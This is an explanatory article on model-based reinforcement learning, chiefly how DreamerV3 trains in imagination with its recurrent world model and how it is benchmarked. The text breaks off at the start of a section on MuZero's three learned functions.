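# Model-based reinforcement learning with learned world models: DreamerV3, MuZero and their results across benchmarks

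## What is a learned world model, and how are agents that use one tested?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. A learning algorithm then changes the agent's behaviour to increase its reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a function that predicts what follows from an action. The agent can then try out actions using the model's predictions, where a mistake uses computation but doesn't affect the environment.

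*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses its model to search through possible futures before each move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns its behaviour from experience that its model generates.

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives both a narrow and a wide definition of "world model". In the narrow definition, a world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, together with a predictor of reward. The wide definition includes many kinds of general-purpose simulators, and researchers still disagree about whether a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora qualifies. DreamerV3 and MuZero fit the narrow definition, except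 that their models predict the next latent state, an internal vector that represents the situation and need not resemble anything on the screen.

### States, values and the Bellman update

A maze from an early paper, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, illustrates the basic terms. It is a grid of 6 by 9 cells with a start, a goal and some barriers. The *state* is the cell the agent is in. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a barrier leaves the agent where it was. Entering the goal gives a *reward* of 1, and the agent then begins again from the start. Every other move gives a reward of 0. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained agent's policy might give all four actions equal probability.

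Reward now usually counts for more than reward later. A reward that arrives t moves after the next one is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted future rewards. If γ = 0.95, the policy always follows the shortest path, and only rewards from the current trip count, then the cell next to the goal is worth 1, a cell one move farther away is worth 0.95, and a cell ten moves from the goal is worth about 0.63. Cells far from the goal are worth much less under the beginner's policy, because the agent wanders before it arrives.

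The agent knows none of these numbers at first. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s, and after each move it corrects that estimate with a Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. If every estimate starts at 0 and α = 0.1, the estimate for the last move rises to 0.1 when the agent first reaches the goal. If the agent takes the same route on its second trip, the estimate for the second-to-last move rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. The reward's effect on the estimates spreads back about one cell per trip, which is why learning from real moves alone is so slow.

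A game played from screen images has far too many states to list in a table, so modern agents use neural networks instead. A single image may also leave out relevant information, such as which way a ball is moving, in which case the network has to infer the state from several past observations.

### Three uses for a model

A model-based agent in a maze learns to predict where each move leads and what reward it earns. It can use this knowledge to generate training data, to search before acting, or to improve the internal features its policy uses. A model-free agent learns the maze without planning in a model or training on a model's predictions.

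Generating training data is the idea behind Dyna, which dates from 1990. In the version that uses the update above, the loop runs as follows:

1. Make a real move and observe the reward and the next cell.
2. Apply the Bellman update to that move.
3. Record the outcome in the model.
4. Pick a cell and an action, look up the predicted outcome in the model, and apply the same update. Repeat this k times before the next real move.

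Planning here is ordinary learning on imagined moves. Sutton compared k = 0, 10 and 100 in a closely related loop that stores a separate policy. With k = 100, the agent had generally found the optimal path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without planning had learned only one useful step, the last one, while the agent with planning already had a policy covering much of the maze.

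Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, repeated the exercise on a similar maze, with 3,000 real moves and thirty runs per agent. The agent with no imagined updates reached the goal 3.5 times on average. Five imagined updates per real move raised the average to 39.2, and fifty raised it to 52.0, so ten times as many updates added only a third more arrivals. Rawat also moved the one gap in the wall after 1,000 moves, without any signal to the agent. By then, the agent with fifty updates had reached the goal 42.2 times on average. Its model at first still showed the old gap, but occasional random moves eventually led the agent to the new one, and the model and value estimates then adjusted quickly.

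An agent can also use its model to search before acting. At a fork in the maze, it rolls the model forward along each branch, adds the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the cell where the rollout stops, and takes the first move of the best route. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this decision-time planning and contrast it with background planning, of which Dyna is a classic example. They say decision-time planning adapts quickly to new situations but may not be enough when rewards are rare or far ahead. Background planning often needs less data, but the resulting policy can be as brittle in unfamiliar situations as a model-free one. MuZero combines the two, since its search both chooses its moves and supplies the targets used to train its policy. DreamerV3 acts directly from its policy, without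 search.

Learning to predict can improve an agent's features without any imagined experience. In the maze, the state is a cell number, so the agent has no features to learn. If it instead sees a camera image of the maze, its network has to learn which pixels matter, and training the network to predict the next state and the reward helps with that. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build MR.Q, an agent described in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its encoder learns by predicting rewards, the next state's features and the end of the episode. Standard model-free methods then learn a value function and a policy from the encoder's features.

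They hypothesize that model-based objectives help because of the learned representation "rather than the model itself". They also prove, for a simplified linear version, that the error in value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted worst-case error in predicted reward and features. At γ = 0.95 that factor is 20, so small prediction errors can lead to much larger errors in value.

MR.Q counts as model-free because it never plans or trains on rollouts. If learning to predict explains even part of model-based agents' advantage, every comparison between a model-based agent and an older model-free one is harder to interpret. The model-based agent might win because of imagined rollouts or search, or only because it was also trained to predict.

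### What fewer real interactions cost

The usual argument for a world model is sample efficiency, meaning better performance for each unit of real interaction. In robotics and health care such interaction is slow and expensive, which is why *AltNet* (2025) treats sample efficiency as central. The argument is weaker where a fast simulator exists, because there is less need to save steps. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the survival game Crafter to run about 250 times faster. PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, then took a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor and averaged 90% of the optimal reward.

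When real environment steps are hard to collect, agents can use more computation to learn from fewer of them. Dyna, for example, makes k extra updates from its learned model after each real step. According to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, it needs about k times the computation of model-free Q-learning per real step, but an order of magnitude fewer real steps.

Model-free agents can make the same trade by keeping past experience in a replay buffer and training on it repeatedly. The replay ratio measures how heavily they do so, but the term has two definitions. In *AltNet* it is the number of gradient updates (adjustments of the network's weights) per environment step, which *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) calls the updates-to-data ratio. Hafner and colleagues count the time steps replayed in training for each time step collected. Their batches hold 1,024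 time steps, so their ratio of 32 on Atari means one update per 32 decisions. Under the first definition, a ratio of 32 would mean 32 updates per decision, about a thousand times as many.

More replay helps up to a point, then harms performance. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), the data needed to reach a given performance fell towards a floor, following a power law in the number of updates per data point. In the *AltNet* experiments, SAC, a model-free control algorithm, improved when the number of updates per data point rose from 1 to 8, but did much worse at 32.

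Replaying a stored transition also takes less time than generating one with a model. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) trained the model-free agent Rainbow on about 100,000 real interactions and 3.2 million replayed samples. SimPLe, an early model-based Atari agent, used 15.2 million samples from its model with a comparable number of real interactions. A fair test of a world model therefore lets the model-free agent replay more as well.

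Search adds computation to each decision because each simulation runs the learned networks again, whereas acting directly from a policy takes a single pass. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari.

### The benchmarks

Budgets are measured in frames or steps. A frame is one tick of the game or simulator, and a step is one decision by the agent. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames. The budgets below come from Hafner and colleagues, except those for Crafter and Craftax, which come from Matthews and colleagues, and the one for board games, which comes from Schrittwieser and colleagues.

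| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Go, chess, shogi | Precise lookahead over many moves | No standard limit on play; MuZero trained on 1 million batches of 2,048 |
| Atari, 57 games | Control from screen images in very different games | 200M frames (50M steps) per game |
| Atari 100k, 26 games | Learning from about two hours of play | 400,000 frames (100,000 steps) per game |
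| DeepMind Control | Continuous actions: balance, locomotion, manipulation | 500,000 frames for 18 tasks with body-sensor input; 1M for 20 tasks with image input |
| ProcGen, 16 games | Generalisation across randomly generated levels | 50M frames, with no action repeat; other papers differ |
| DMLab, 30 tasks | Spatial and temporal reasoning in 3D scenes | 100M frames; earlier agents used 1 to 10 billion |
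| BSuite, 23 environments | Memory, exploration, credit assignment, robustness to noise and reward scale | Set separately for each environment |
| Crafter | Survival, exploration and tool-making in a 2D world; 22 achievements | 1M steps |
| Craftax | A harder Crafter with nine floors and 65 achievements | 1M or 1 billion steps |
| Minecraft diamond task | Twelve items in sequence, from rare rewards in a random 3D world | 100M steps |

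The number of environment steps an agent is allowed affects what a benchmark measures. Crafter's inventor meant it to test generalisation, deep exploration and long-term reasoning, but Matthews and colleagues argue that the limit of a million steps has turned it largely into a test of sample efficiency. The step budget also affects who has enough computing power to take part. Hafner and colleagues report that one DreamerV3 run on a single A100 GPU takes 7.7 days for 200 million Atari frames, and about a tenth of a day for Atari 100k.

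### Turning many games into one number

Raw scores from different games cannot simply go into one average, since one game pays out single points and another thousands. Atari papers therefore rescale each score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (reference human − random play)

Random play gets a normalised score of 0 and the reference human gets 1, or 100%. The human record can be far above the reference human's score, and the gap varies by game, so "superhuman" can describe very different standards of play. In the reference scores that Hafner and colleagues list for Breakout, random play earns 2 points, the human gamer 30 and the human record is 864, a normalised score of about 31. In Private Eye, the record's normalised score is only about 1.5.

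Researchers then have to summarise dozens of such scores, traditionally with the mean or the median. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. Five invented scores for each of two agents show how the three measures differ. With only five scores, a quarter rounds down to one, so the interquartile mean drops one score at each end.

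| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Agent A leads on the mean because it scored 10.0 in game 5. It leads on the median because the median doesn't reflect how badly it failed at games 1 and 2. B leads on the interquartile mean. If A had scored 1.1 in game 5, its mean would drop to 0.60, below B's, but its median and interquartile mean would stay the same. No single figure is enough to decide which agent is better. A wins three of the five games, but someone who wants competence in every game should still prefer B.

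Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of published Atari agents at 200 million frames also changed with the choice of summary statistic. They then trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, where most papers report three or five runs. Median scores were so noisy that a reliable comparison would take roughly 50 to 100 runs. Some papers had reported the best score during training and others the final score, and this difference changed results on the benchmark by more than the claimed improvements. Agarwal and colleagues recommended publishing every run and reporting confidence intervals.

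In 2026, Zidan and colleagues still count fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems. DreamerV3's results come from five runs per task on most benchmarks, ten on BSuite and Minecraft, and one on ProcGen, so a narrow lead on ProcGen is weak evidence of better performance.

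## How does DreamerV3 learn from imagined experience?

DreamerV3 applies Dyna's idea of learning from imagined moves to environments far too large to represent in a table. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three neural networks: the world model, a *critic* that estimates the value of a state, and an *actor*, which is the policy.

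### One training cycle

1. The actor plays in the real environment. At each step it samples one action from its policy, without any search, and a replay buffer with room for 5 million steps stores the result.
2. The training loop draws a batch of 16 sequences from the buffer, each 64 steps long. The newest experience goes in first, and randomly chosen older sequences fill the rest.
3. The world model trains on this batch of real experience.
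4. Starting from latent states in the batch, the actor and the world model produce rollouts of 15 steps. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues, and the actor picks again.
5. The critic trains to predict the return of these rollouts, meaning the discounted sum of rewards. The actor trains to make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic had predicted.

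The agent goes on playing while the networks train, and the cycle repeats until the step budget runs out.

The actor trains mostly on imagined data. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, adopt DreamerV3's settings for this stage and start one rollout from every replayed step, giving 1,024 rollouts of 15 steps, or 15,360 imagined steps per update. On the full Atari benchmark, DreamerV3 makes one update per 32 decisions, or 480 imagined steps for each real one. On Atari 100k, Hafner and colleagues raise the replay ratio to 128, which means one update per 8 decisions and 1,920 imagined steps for each real one, compared with at most 100 for Sutton's maze agent.

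### The six parts of the world model

The world model is a recurrent state-space model, usually shortened to RSSM. Its latent state has two halves. One is a memory, h, which carries information forward from earlier steps. The other is a code, z, which describes the current observation. The model has six parts, all of them neural networks:

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous memory, previous code, previous action | New memory h |
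| Encoder | Memory h and the real observation x | Code z |
| Dynamics predictor | Memory h only | Predicted code ẑ |
| Reward predictor | h and z | Reward |
| Continuation predictor | h and z | Whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | h and z | Reconstruction of the observation |

The encoder and the dynamics predictor both produce a code for the same moment, but only the encoder uses the observation. Suppose the agent turns a corner in a 3D maze. The encoder produces a code from the new image. The dynamics predictor has only the memory of earlier images and the fact that the agent turned, so it gives probabilities for what might be there. During training on real data, the model uses the encoder's code. In imagination there is no new image to encode, so the model uses a sample from the dynamics predictor instead.

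The actor and critic work directly on h and z, so imagination does not use the decoder. The decoder's purpose is to provide a training signal for the encoder, though it also lets researchers look at the model's predictions. In one demonstration, the model received five frames of an unseen video and the full list of actions, then predicted the next 45 frames.

The code is a list of discrete variables, each with a fixed number of options (64 in the default model of 200 million parameters). The encoder outputs a probability for each option, and the model samples one. Sampling a discrete option has no derivative, so it would normally block the training signal. DreamerV3 uses a *straight-through gradient*, which passes the signal back to the probabilities as if the sampling step were not there.

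### Three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. The world model's loss at each time step is

L = 1 × L_pred + 1 × L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss, L_pred, covers the decoder, the reward predictor and the continuation predictor. It is the negative log probability that they assign to the real observation, reward and continuation flag.

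The dynamics loss and the representation loss both compare the encoder's distribution, q, with the dynamics predictor's distribution, p:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q agree and grows as p gives less probability to the options that q favours. If a variable has two options, with q at 90% and 10% and p at 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

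The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, leaves a value unchanged but blocks training from adjusting whatever produced it. The two losses therefore have the same value but train different networks. L_dyn holds the encoder's code fixed and moves the prediction towards it, while L_rep holds the prediction fixed and moves the code towards it, which makes codes easier to predict.

If the encoder gave every image the same code, the dynamics predictor would always be right, but the code would contain no information about the image. DreamerV3 reduces this risk by weighting L_rep at a tenth of L_dyn, so most of the adjustment comes from better prediction and only a little from simpler codes.

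As further protection, DreamerV3 clips both losses so they never fall below 1 nat, a technique known as *free bits*. If the divergence falls to 0.6 nats, for example, both losses stay at 1 and provide no gradient. Training then concentrates on reconstruction and reward until the divergence rises above 1 nat again.

Earlier world models needed the weight on the representation loss to be adjusted for the kind of image. Detailed 3D scenes contain many details that are irrelevant to control, so they need a large weight to push the model towards simpler representations. In a simple 2D game, the ball may be a single pixel, and the same weight could make the model discard it. Hafner and colleagues found that combining free bits with a small representation loss worked for both.

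The divergence also spiked occasionally in earlier experiments. It can become infinite if p gives zero probability to an option that has nonzero probability under q. DreamerV3 prevents this by making every distribution a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform probability. With 64 options, no option's probability can fall below about 0.00016, and the divergence for one variable cannot exceed about 8.7 nats.

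### The critic and the lambda-return

A rollout ends after 15 steps, but important rewards may come much later. DreamerV3's discount is 0.997, so a reward 15 steps away keeps about 96% of its weight. If an environment gave the same reward at every step forever, the imagined steps would account for only about 4% of a state's value, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

The *lambda-return* combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates. In the notation of Burchi and Timofte, which attaches each reward to the state it leads to, the formula is

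Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ cₜ₊₁ [(1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁]

Here V is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the last imagined state, R equals V. λ, which DreamerV3 sets to 0.95, controls how much the calculation relies on the rest of the rollout. With λ = 0 it would use one reward and then the critic, like the Bellman update in the maze, while with λ = 1 it would add up every imagined reward and use the critic only at the end.

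Take an invented rollout of three steps from a state s₀. The third move earns a reward of 1, the first two earn nothing, and the episode continues. The critic's estimates for the three states reached are 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

- R₃ = V(s₃) = 2.0
- R₂ = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.0 + 0.95 × 2.0) = 2.994
- R₁ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 2.994) = 2.886
- R₀ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 2.886) = 2.773

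If the critic's estimate for s₀ was 0.7, training now moves it towards 2.773. The reward affects all three earlier states in a single update, whereas in the maze its effect spread back about one cell per trip. If the model had predicted that the episode ended with the third move, c₃ would be 0 and the estimate of 2.0 would not count towards the return. R₂ would then be 1, and R₀ would be only 0.984. An error in the continuation prediction can therefore change the target as much as an error in the reward prediction.

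The return also depends heavily on the critic. In this example, if the critic's estimate for s₃ were too high by 1, R₀ would be too high by about 0.89. The critic trains on targets built from its own outputs, so such errors can compound.

Hafner and colleagues took several precautions against this. An extra loss term keeps the critic close to a moving average of its own past weights. The output weights of the critic and the reward predictor start at zero, because random initial weights sometimes produced large imaginary rewards that delayed learning. The critic also trains on the real rewards in the replayed sequences, with a weight of 0.3, which helps where rewards are hard for the model to predict.

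### The actor and the scale of returns

The actor's loss, summed over the imagined steps, is

L = −Σ { sg[(Rₜ − V(sₜ)) / max(1, S)] × ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H[π] }

The difference Rₜ − V(sₜ) measures how much better the rollout went than the critic predicted. In the example, it is 2.773 − 0.7, or about 2.07. Because the difference is positive, training raises the probability π of the action taken in s₀, whereas a negative difference would lower it. This is the Reinforce estimator, a standard method that works for both discrete and continuous actions.

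H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the second term rewards the actor for continuing to explore. The term's weight, η, is 0.0003 in every environment.

A fixed entropy weight only works if returns are roughly the same size across tasks. In a game with returns in the thousands, the entropy term would be negligible, and the policy could settle on one behaviour before exploring. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by S, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns in the batch, smoothed over time.

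Using percentiles limits the effect of rare outcomes. Suppose nearly all returns in a batch lie between 0 and 10, but one is 1,000. Dividing by the full range would shrink the difference between returns of 2 and 8 to 0.006, while dividing by the percentile range, which is about 10, leaves a difference of 0.6. This matters most in randomised environments, where some episodes offer more reward than others.

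The max(1, S) means that DreamerV3 shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones. If rewards are rare and the agent has found none, the differences between imagined returns are mostly network error. Dividing by a tiny S would turn that error into a strong training signal that outweighs the entropy term. According to Hafner and colleagues, common alternatives can also amplify noise, including normalising the advantages (the differences R − V) and dividing by the standard deviation of rewards or returns when it is close to zero. They also considered holding the policy's entropy at a fixed target, which was robust but explored slowly when rewards were sparse.

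### Symlog and two-hot targets

Differences in scale also make prediction harder. A winning score in Pong is 21 points, while the human record in Video Pinball is about 89 million. A network trained with squared error receives a training signal proportional to its error, so a learning rate that works for one game can fail in the other.

DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

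symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog of 1,000 is about 6.9, and that of a million is about 13.8. Negative numbers keep their sign, so −1,000 becomes −6.9. Small numbers hardly change, with 0.1 becoming 0.095. If a network outputs 0 when the target is 1,000, the error is 6.9 instead of 1,000. The agent applies the inverse function, symexp, to convert predictions back to the original units. DreamerV3 applies symlog to vector observations, such as joint positions, both at the encoder's input and in the decoder's target.

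Symlog alone gives wrong averages when the target is random. If an action earns 0 half the time and 1,000 the other half, its expected reward is 500. A network trained by squared error on the symlog values learns their average, about 3.45, which converts back to a reward of only about 31.

DreamerV3 uses *two-hot* targets for rewards and returns. The network outputs probabilities over bins that range from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or roughly minus to plus 485 million, and are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. Each target is represented by weights on the two bins on either side of it. If these bins were at symexp(6) ≈ 402 and symexp(7) ≈ 1,096, a target of 1,000 would put a weight of 0.14 on the lower bin and 0.86 on the upper, because 0.14 × 402 + 0.86 × 1,096 is about 1,000. The prediction is the average of all bins, weighted by their probabilities. If the target is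 randomly 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, the network learns to put half its probability on 0 and half on the two bins around 1,000, which gives the correct average of 500.

The network trains as a classifier, so its loss depends on the probabilities it assigns to the bins, not on the bins' values. Mispredicting a reward of a million produces a training signal no larger than mispredicting a reward of 1. This and the scaling of returns let DreamerV3 use the same learning rate, loss weights and entropy weight for Atari, robot control and Minecraft.

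DreamerV3's "one configuration" still leaves a few choices to the user. In the experiments in Hafner and colleagues' preprint, the replay ratio ranged from 32 to 1,024 depending on the benchmark's step budget, and the model had 12 million parameters for the control tasks and 200 million for the others. These settings mostly trade computation against data, and they are much easier to choose than a learning rate or an entropy weight.

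The techniques are less useful outside Dreamer. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and Kumar (2023) added them to PPO and used more than 10,000 GPU hours to test the result on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite. They found no general improvement. On Atari, the modified PPO did about as well as ordinary PPO when both used reward clipping, a common way to limit the size of each reward. Without clipping, the modified version did much better than the ordinary one. These results would be expected if the techniques solve the problem of reward scale and little else. Clipping already solves that problem for PPO, although it also discards the difference between a good reward and a very good one.

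### What the ablations found

Hafner and colleagues ran ablations on 14 varied tasks, removing one component at a time and measuring how much performance dropped. Every robustness technique helped on average. The world model's KL terms (the balance between the dynamics and representation losses, together with free bits) had the largest effect, followed by return normalisation and then two-hot prediction of rewards and values. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others, so an agent tuned for a single environment could probably do without several of them.

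In a second set of ablations, Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals shape the latent state. In one version, they stopped the gradients from reconstruction, so the encoder learned nothing from the decoder. In another, they stopped the gradients from reward and value prediction. DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, and the reward and value gradients improved it further on only some tasks. This is surprising because reconstruction doesn't distinguish objects that matter to the task, such as a ball, from the background, and many successful agents, including MuZero, learn from reward and value alone. The result also suggests that a world model could learn much of what it needs from video without any rewards.

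The result depends partly on the relative sizes of the losses. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the reward loss in DreamerV2, the previous version, was about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss. When they raised the reward loss's weight from 1 to 10 or 100 on three robot-arm tasks, the agent learned from considerably fewer steps.

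In one of their examples, the task is to pull up a lever, and both agents learned from the same fixed set of recorded data. With the default weight, the model had learned that the lever moves when the arm moves, so it predicted a successful pull in a case where the arm had missed. With a weight of 100, the model correctly predicted that the lever stayed down.

But Ma and colleagues also trained a version on reward alone, without the observation loss, and it performed worse and varied more between runs. Increasing the weight on the reward did not make up for the missing observations. Their results support Hafner and colleagues' main point that rewards alone carry too little information to train this kind of model efficiently. The results also show that DreamerV2's default weights made too little use of the available rewards.

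Neither experiment shows that the model has to reproduce pixels. Three papers from March 2026 replaced the decoder with other ways to learn from observations. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira and colleagues kept the rest of DreamerV3 unchanged and trained the latent state to match the encoder's features of the current image. A model could do this by making all features constant, so the loss also pushes different features to carry different information. The change reduced the computation needed for training. The agent in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* predicts the encoder's features for the next image. It improved on memory and navigation tasks in DMLab and matched strong agents on the DeepMind Control Suite. The third variant, *Dreamer-CDP*, matched DreamerV3 on Crafter.

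As of 2026, the best reading of the 14-task ablation is therefore that Dreamer needs a rich training signal from its observations, but not necessarily reconstruction. DreamerV3 used reconstruction as that signal, and Hafner and colleagues stopped its gradients without substituting another.

### Larger models and more updates

Hafner and colleagues trained six sizes of DreamerV3, with 12, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 million parameters, on Crafter and one DMLab task, using the same hyperparameters for every size. Performance rose with every increase in size, and larger models needed fewer environment steps to reach a given score. Raising the replay ratio had a similar effect.

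A DreamerV3 user with few environment steps but plenty of computing power can apparently get better results by using a bigger model or more updates. This is unusual in reinforcement learning, where a larger network often needs new settings before it trains at all, and training more on replayed data can hurt performance, as it did for SAC in the *AltNet* experiments.

Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, however. Hafner and colleagues report that on the two control benchmarks, the 12-million-parameter model did as well as the 200-million-parameter one and ran much faster. Extra capacity presumably helps more when the environment is complex, as in a 3D maze or a survival game, than when it is a simulated walker with a dozen joints.

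### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

The recurrent state-space model first appeared in 2019 in PlaNet, an agent that had no actor and chose each action by planning in the model. DreamerV1 (2020) added an actor and a critic and trained them in imagination, but it handled only continuous control, such as simulated robots. DreamerV2 (2021) replaced the continuous code with discrete variables and surpassed human performance on Atari, but it still needed different settings for different domains.

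DreamerV3 kept this design and added the robustness techniques. Its other changes include a recurrent network split into eight blocks, which allows more memory units with less computation, and an optimiser that limits each gradient in proportion to the size of the weights it would change. With these changes, it became the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum.

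### Transformers and diffusion in place of the recurrent model

Recurrent networks are slow to train because they process a sequence one step at a time. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can process all steps of a training sequence at once, and several groups have tried them as world models.

*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps most of Dreamer's design, including the discrete code and the training in imagination, but uses a transformer as the sequence model. It keeps sequences short by merging each code and action into a single token, the unit that a transformer processes, whereas an earlier agent used separate tokens for code, action and reward. Zhang and colleagues report that training on 1.85 hours of Atari play took 4.3 hours on one consumer graphics card.

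STORM trained faster than earlier agents, but its scores were only comparable to DreamerV3's. Burchi and Timofte think predicting the next state was too easy for the architecture. Consecutive frames of a game look much alike, and they found that neighbouring latent states were also very similar, so a model can predict the next state well by changing the current one very little.

TWISTER therefore trains its world model on a harder task. Given the current latent state and the next actions, the model has to pick out the true state up to ten steps ahead from the other states in the batch. The candidates come from randomly cropped and resized images, so the model can't rely on superficial matches.

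TWISTER's ablations on Atari 100k separate the effect of this exercise from that of the transformer. The full model's mean human-normalised score was 162%. It fell to 112% without the exercise, and to 121% when the exercise was kept but DreamerV3's recurrent model replaced the transformer. The two architectures did about equally well without the exercise, so the transformer helped only when the training task required it to predict further ahead. Giving the model the actions was also essential, since the score fell to 111% when it had to identify future states without them.

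Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, departed further from Dreamer by having their agent, DIAMOND, predict the next image itself instead of a compact discrete code. They argue that such a code can lose small details that matter for control, such as a distant traffic light. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To produce the next frame, the model starts from random noise and cleans it up over several passes, guided by recent frames and actions. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. The policy learns from the generated images, using lambda-returns much like DreamerV3's.

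Because DIAMOND's model outputs ordinary frames, a person can play it in place of the game. Alonso and colleagues attribute DIAMOND's gains in some games to more accurate visual details. Each imagined step requires several passes through an image network, which adds computation. Training took about 2.9 days per game on a faster graphics card than the one Zhang and colleagues used. Giving up discrete codes is also a risk, because they help keep small errors from accumulating over a long rollout.

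Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulus*, argue that training the encoder and the dynamics predictor together through the KL terms, as Dreamer does, makes their objectives interfere with each other. Simulus trains three modules separately. One turns observations into tokens, another predicts the next tokens, and the third learns the policy in imagination. The predictor is a retentive network, a relative of the transformer that can also run step by step like a recurrent network. It generates all the tokens of the next observation in parallel. The tokens can represent images, joint positions or the symbols on a map, so the same agent can handle an environment that mixes them.

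Simulus also rewards the policy for exploring. It trains four copies of the prediction layer on different parts of the data and uses the disagreement between their predictions to estimate the model's uncertainty. During imagination, the policy receives a bonus for reaching states where the predictions disagree. The policy then tends to visit such states in the real environment, and the new data improves the model where it was weakest.

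Cohen and colleagues tested the bonus for unfamiliar states on eight Atari games and eight control tasks, and removing it hurt performance badly in both sets. The bonus helped even though an agent with only 100,000 steps could waste some of them on unfamiliar states that have nothing to do with the task. Simulus also benefited from replaying more often the sequences that its model predicts worst, and from replacing two-hot targets with a smoother version that spreads each target over several neighbouring bins. Agents that use many tokens per observation remain slower to train than the alternatives.

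None of these designs has displaced the recurrent model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (November 2026) bases its experiments on DreamerV3 and two of its decoder-free variants, and all three keep the same recurrent dynamics, actor and critic.

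## How does MuZero search with a model that predicts no observations?

DreamerV3 uses its world model only to train a policy. MuZero also uses its model before every move, to look ahead as chess and Go programs do. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) traces the design to AlphaGo, which beat human players at Go in 2016, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch two years later.

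AlphaZero combines a neural network, which gives a policy and a value for any position, with a simulator that contains the exact rules of the game. During search, the simulator computes the position after each move, lists the legal moves and detects the end of the game. MuZero (2019) has no simulator, so it needs a substitute for each of these three functions.

In MuZero, a learned network predicts what follows from a move. The real environment lists the legal moves in the current position, but nothing blocks illegal moves deeper in the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training games. In *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) adds that even the list for the current position is optional, because if the environment accepted illegal moves, the agent would learn that they have a low value.

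A MuZero search can also run past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value no matter how many more moves the search tries.

MuZero also had to handle more kinds of task than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's games have two players and one result at the end, whereas an Atari game has one player and can give rewards of any size at any time.

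### Three functions

MuZero consists of three functions, all neural networks that train together:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

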